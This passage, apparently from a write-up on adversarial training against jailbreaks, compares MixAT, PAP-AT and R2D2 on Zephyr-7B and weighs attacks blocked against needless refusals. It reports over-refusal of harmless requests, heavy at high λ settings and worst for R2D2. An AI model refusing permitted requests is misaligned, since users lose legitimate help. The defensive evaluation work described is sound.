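The setting λ scales the change that training made to the model, so λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 gives the model as trained. On Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1, tested up to 1.5, caused heavy over-refusal. Changing λ takes no further training, so a developer can try several values and only has to run the tests for each.

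### When harmful requests are rare

The right setting depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, and that 1% of the rest sound as harmful as XSTest's prompts. Both shares are invented for illustration. That makes 9,990 harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse. Suppose also that every attacker tries all the attacks in *MixAT*'s test, so that the worst-case success rate applies. The Zephyr-7B results then give:

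| Training | Extra harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked | Extra refusals per blocked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP-AT | 480 | 225 | 2.1 |
| MixAT | 2,480 | 850 | 2.9 |
| R2D2 | 6,510 | 225 | 29 |

MixAT blocks 85% of the attacks and raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by only a quarter of a percentage point. But when one request in 1,000 is an attack, that still means almost three extra refusals of harmless requests for every attack blocked. If one request in 100 were an attack, MixAT would block more than three attacks for every extra refusal.

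Counting the two errors this way doesn't imply that they are equally bad. A user who gets a needless refusal can often reword the question, while a harmful answer may do serious damage or none. Under the original assumptions, moving from PAP-AT to MixAT adds about 3.2 needless refusals for each extra attack blocked. The switch is worthwhile for a developer who considers a successful attack at least that many times as bad as a needless refusal. R2D2 is never the best choice here, because it blocks no more attacks than PAP-AT and refuses far more harmless requests.
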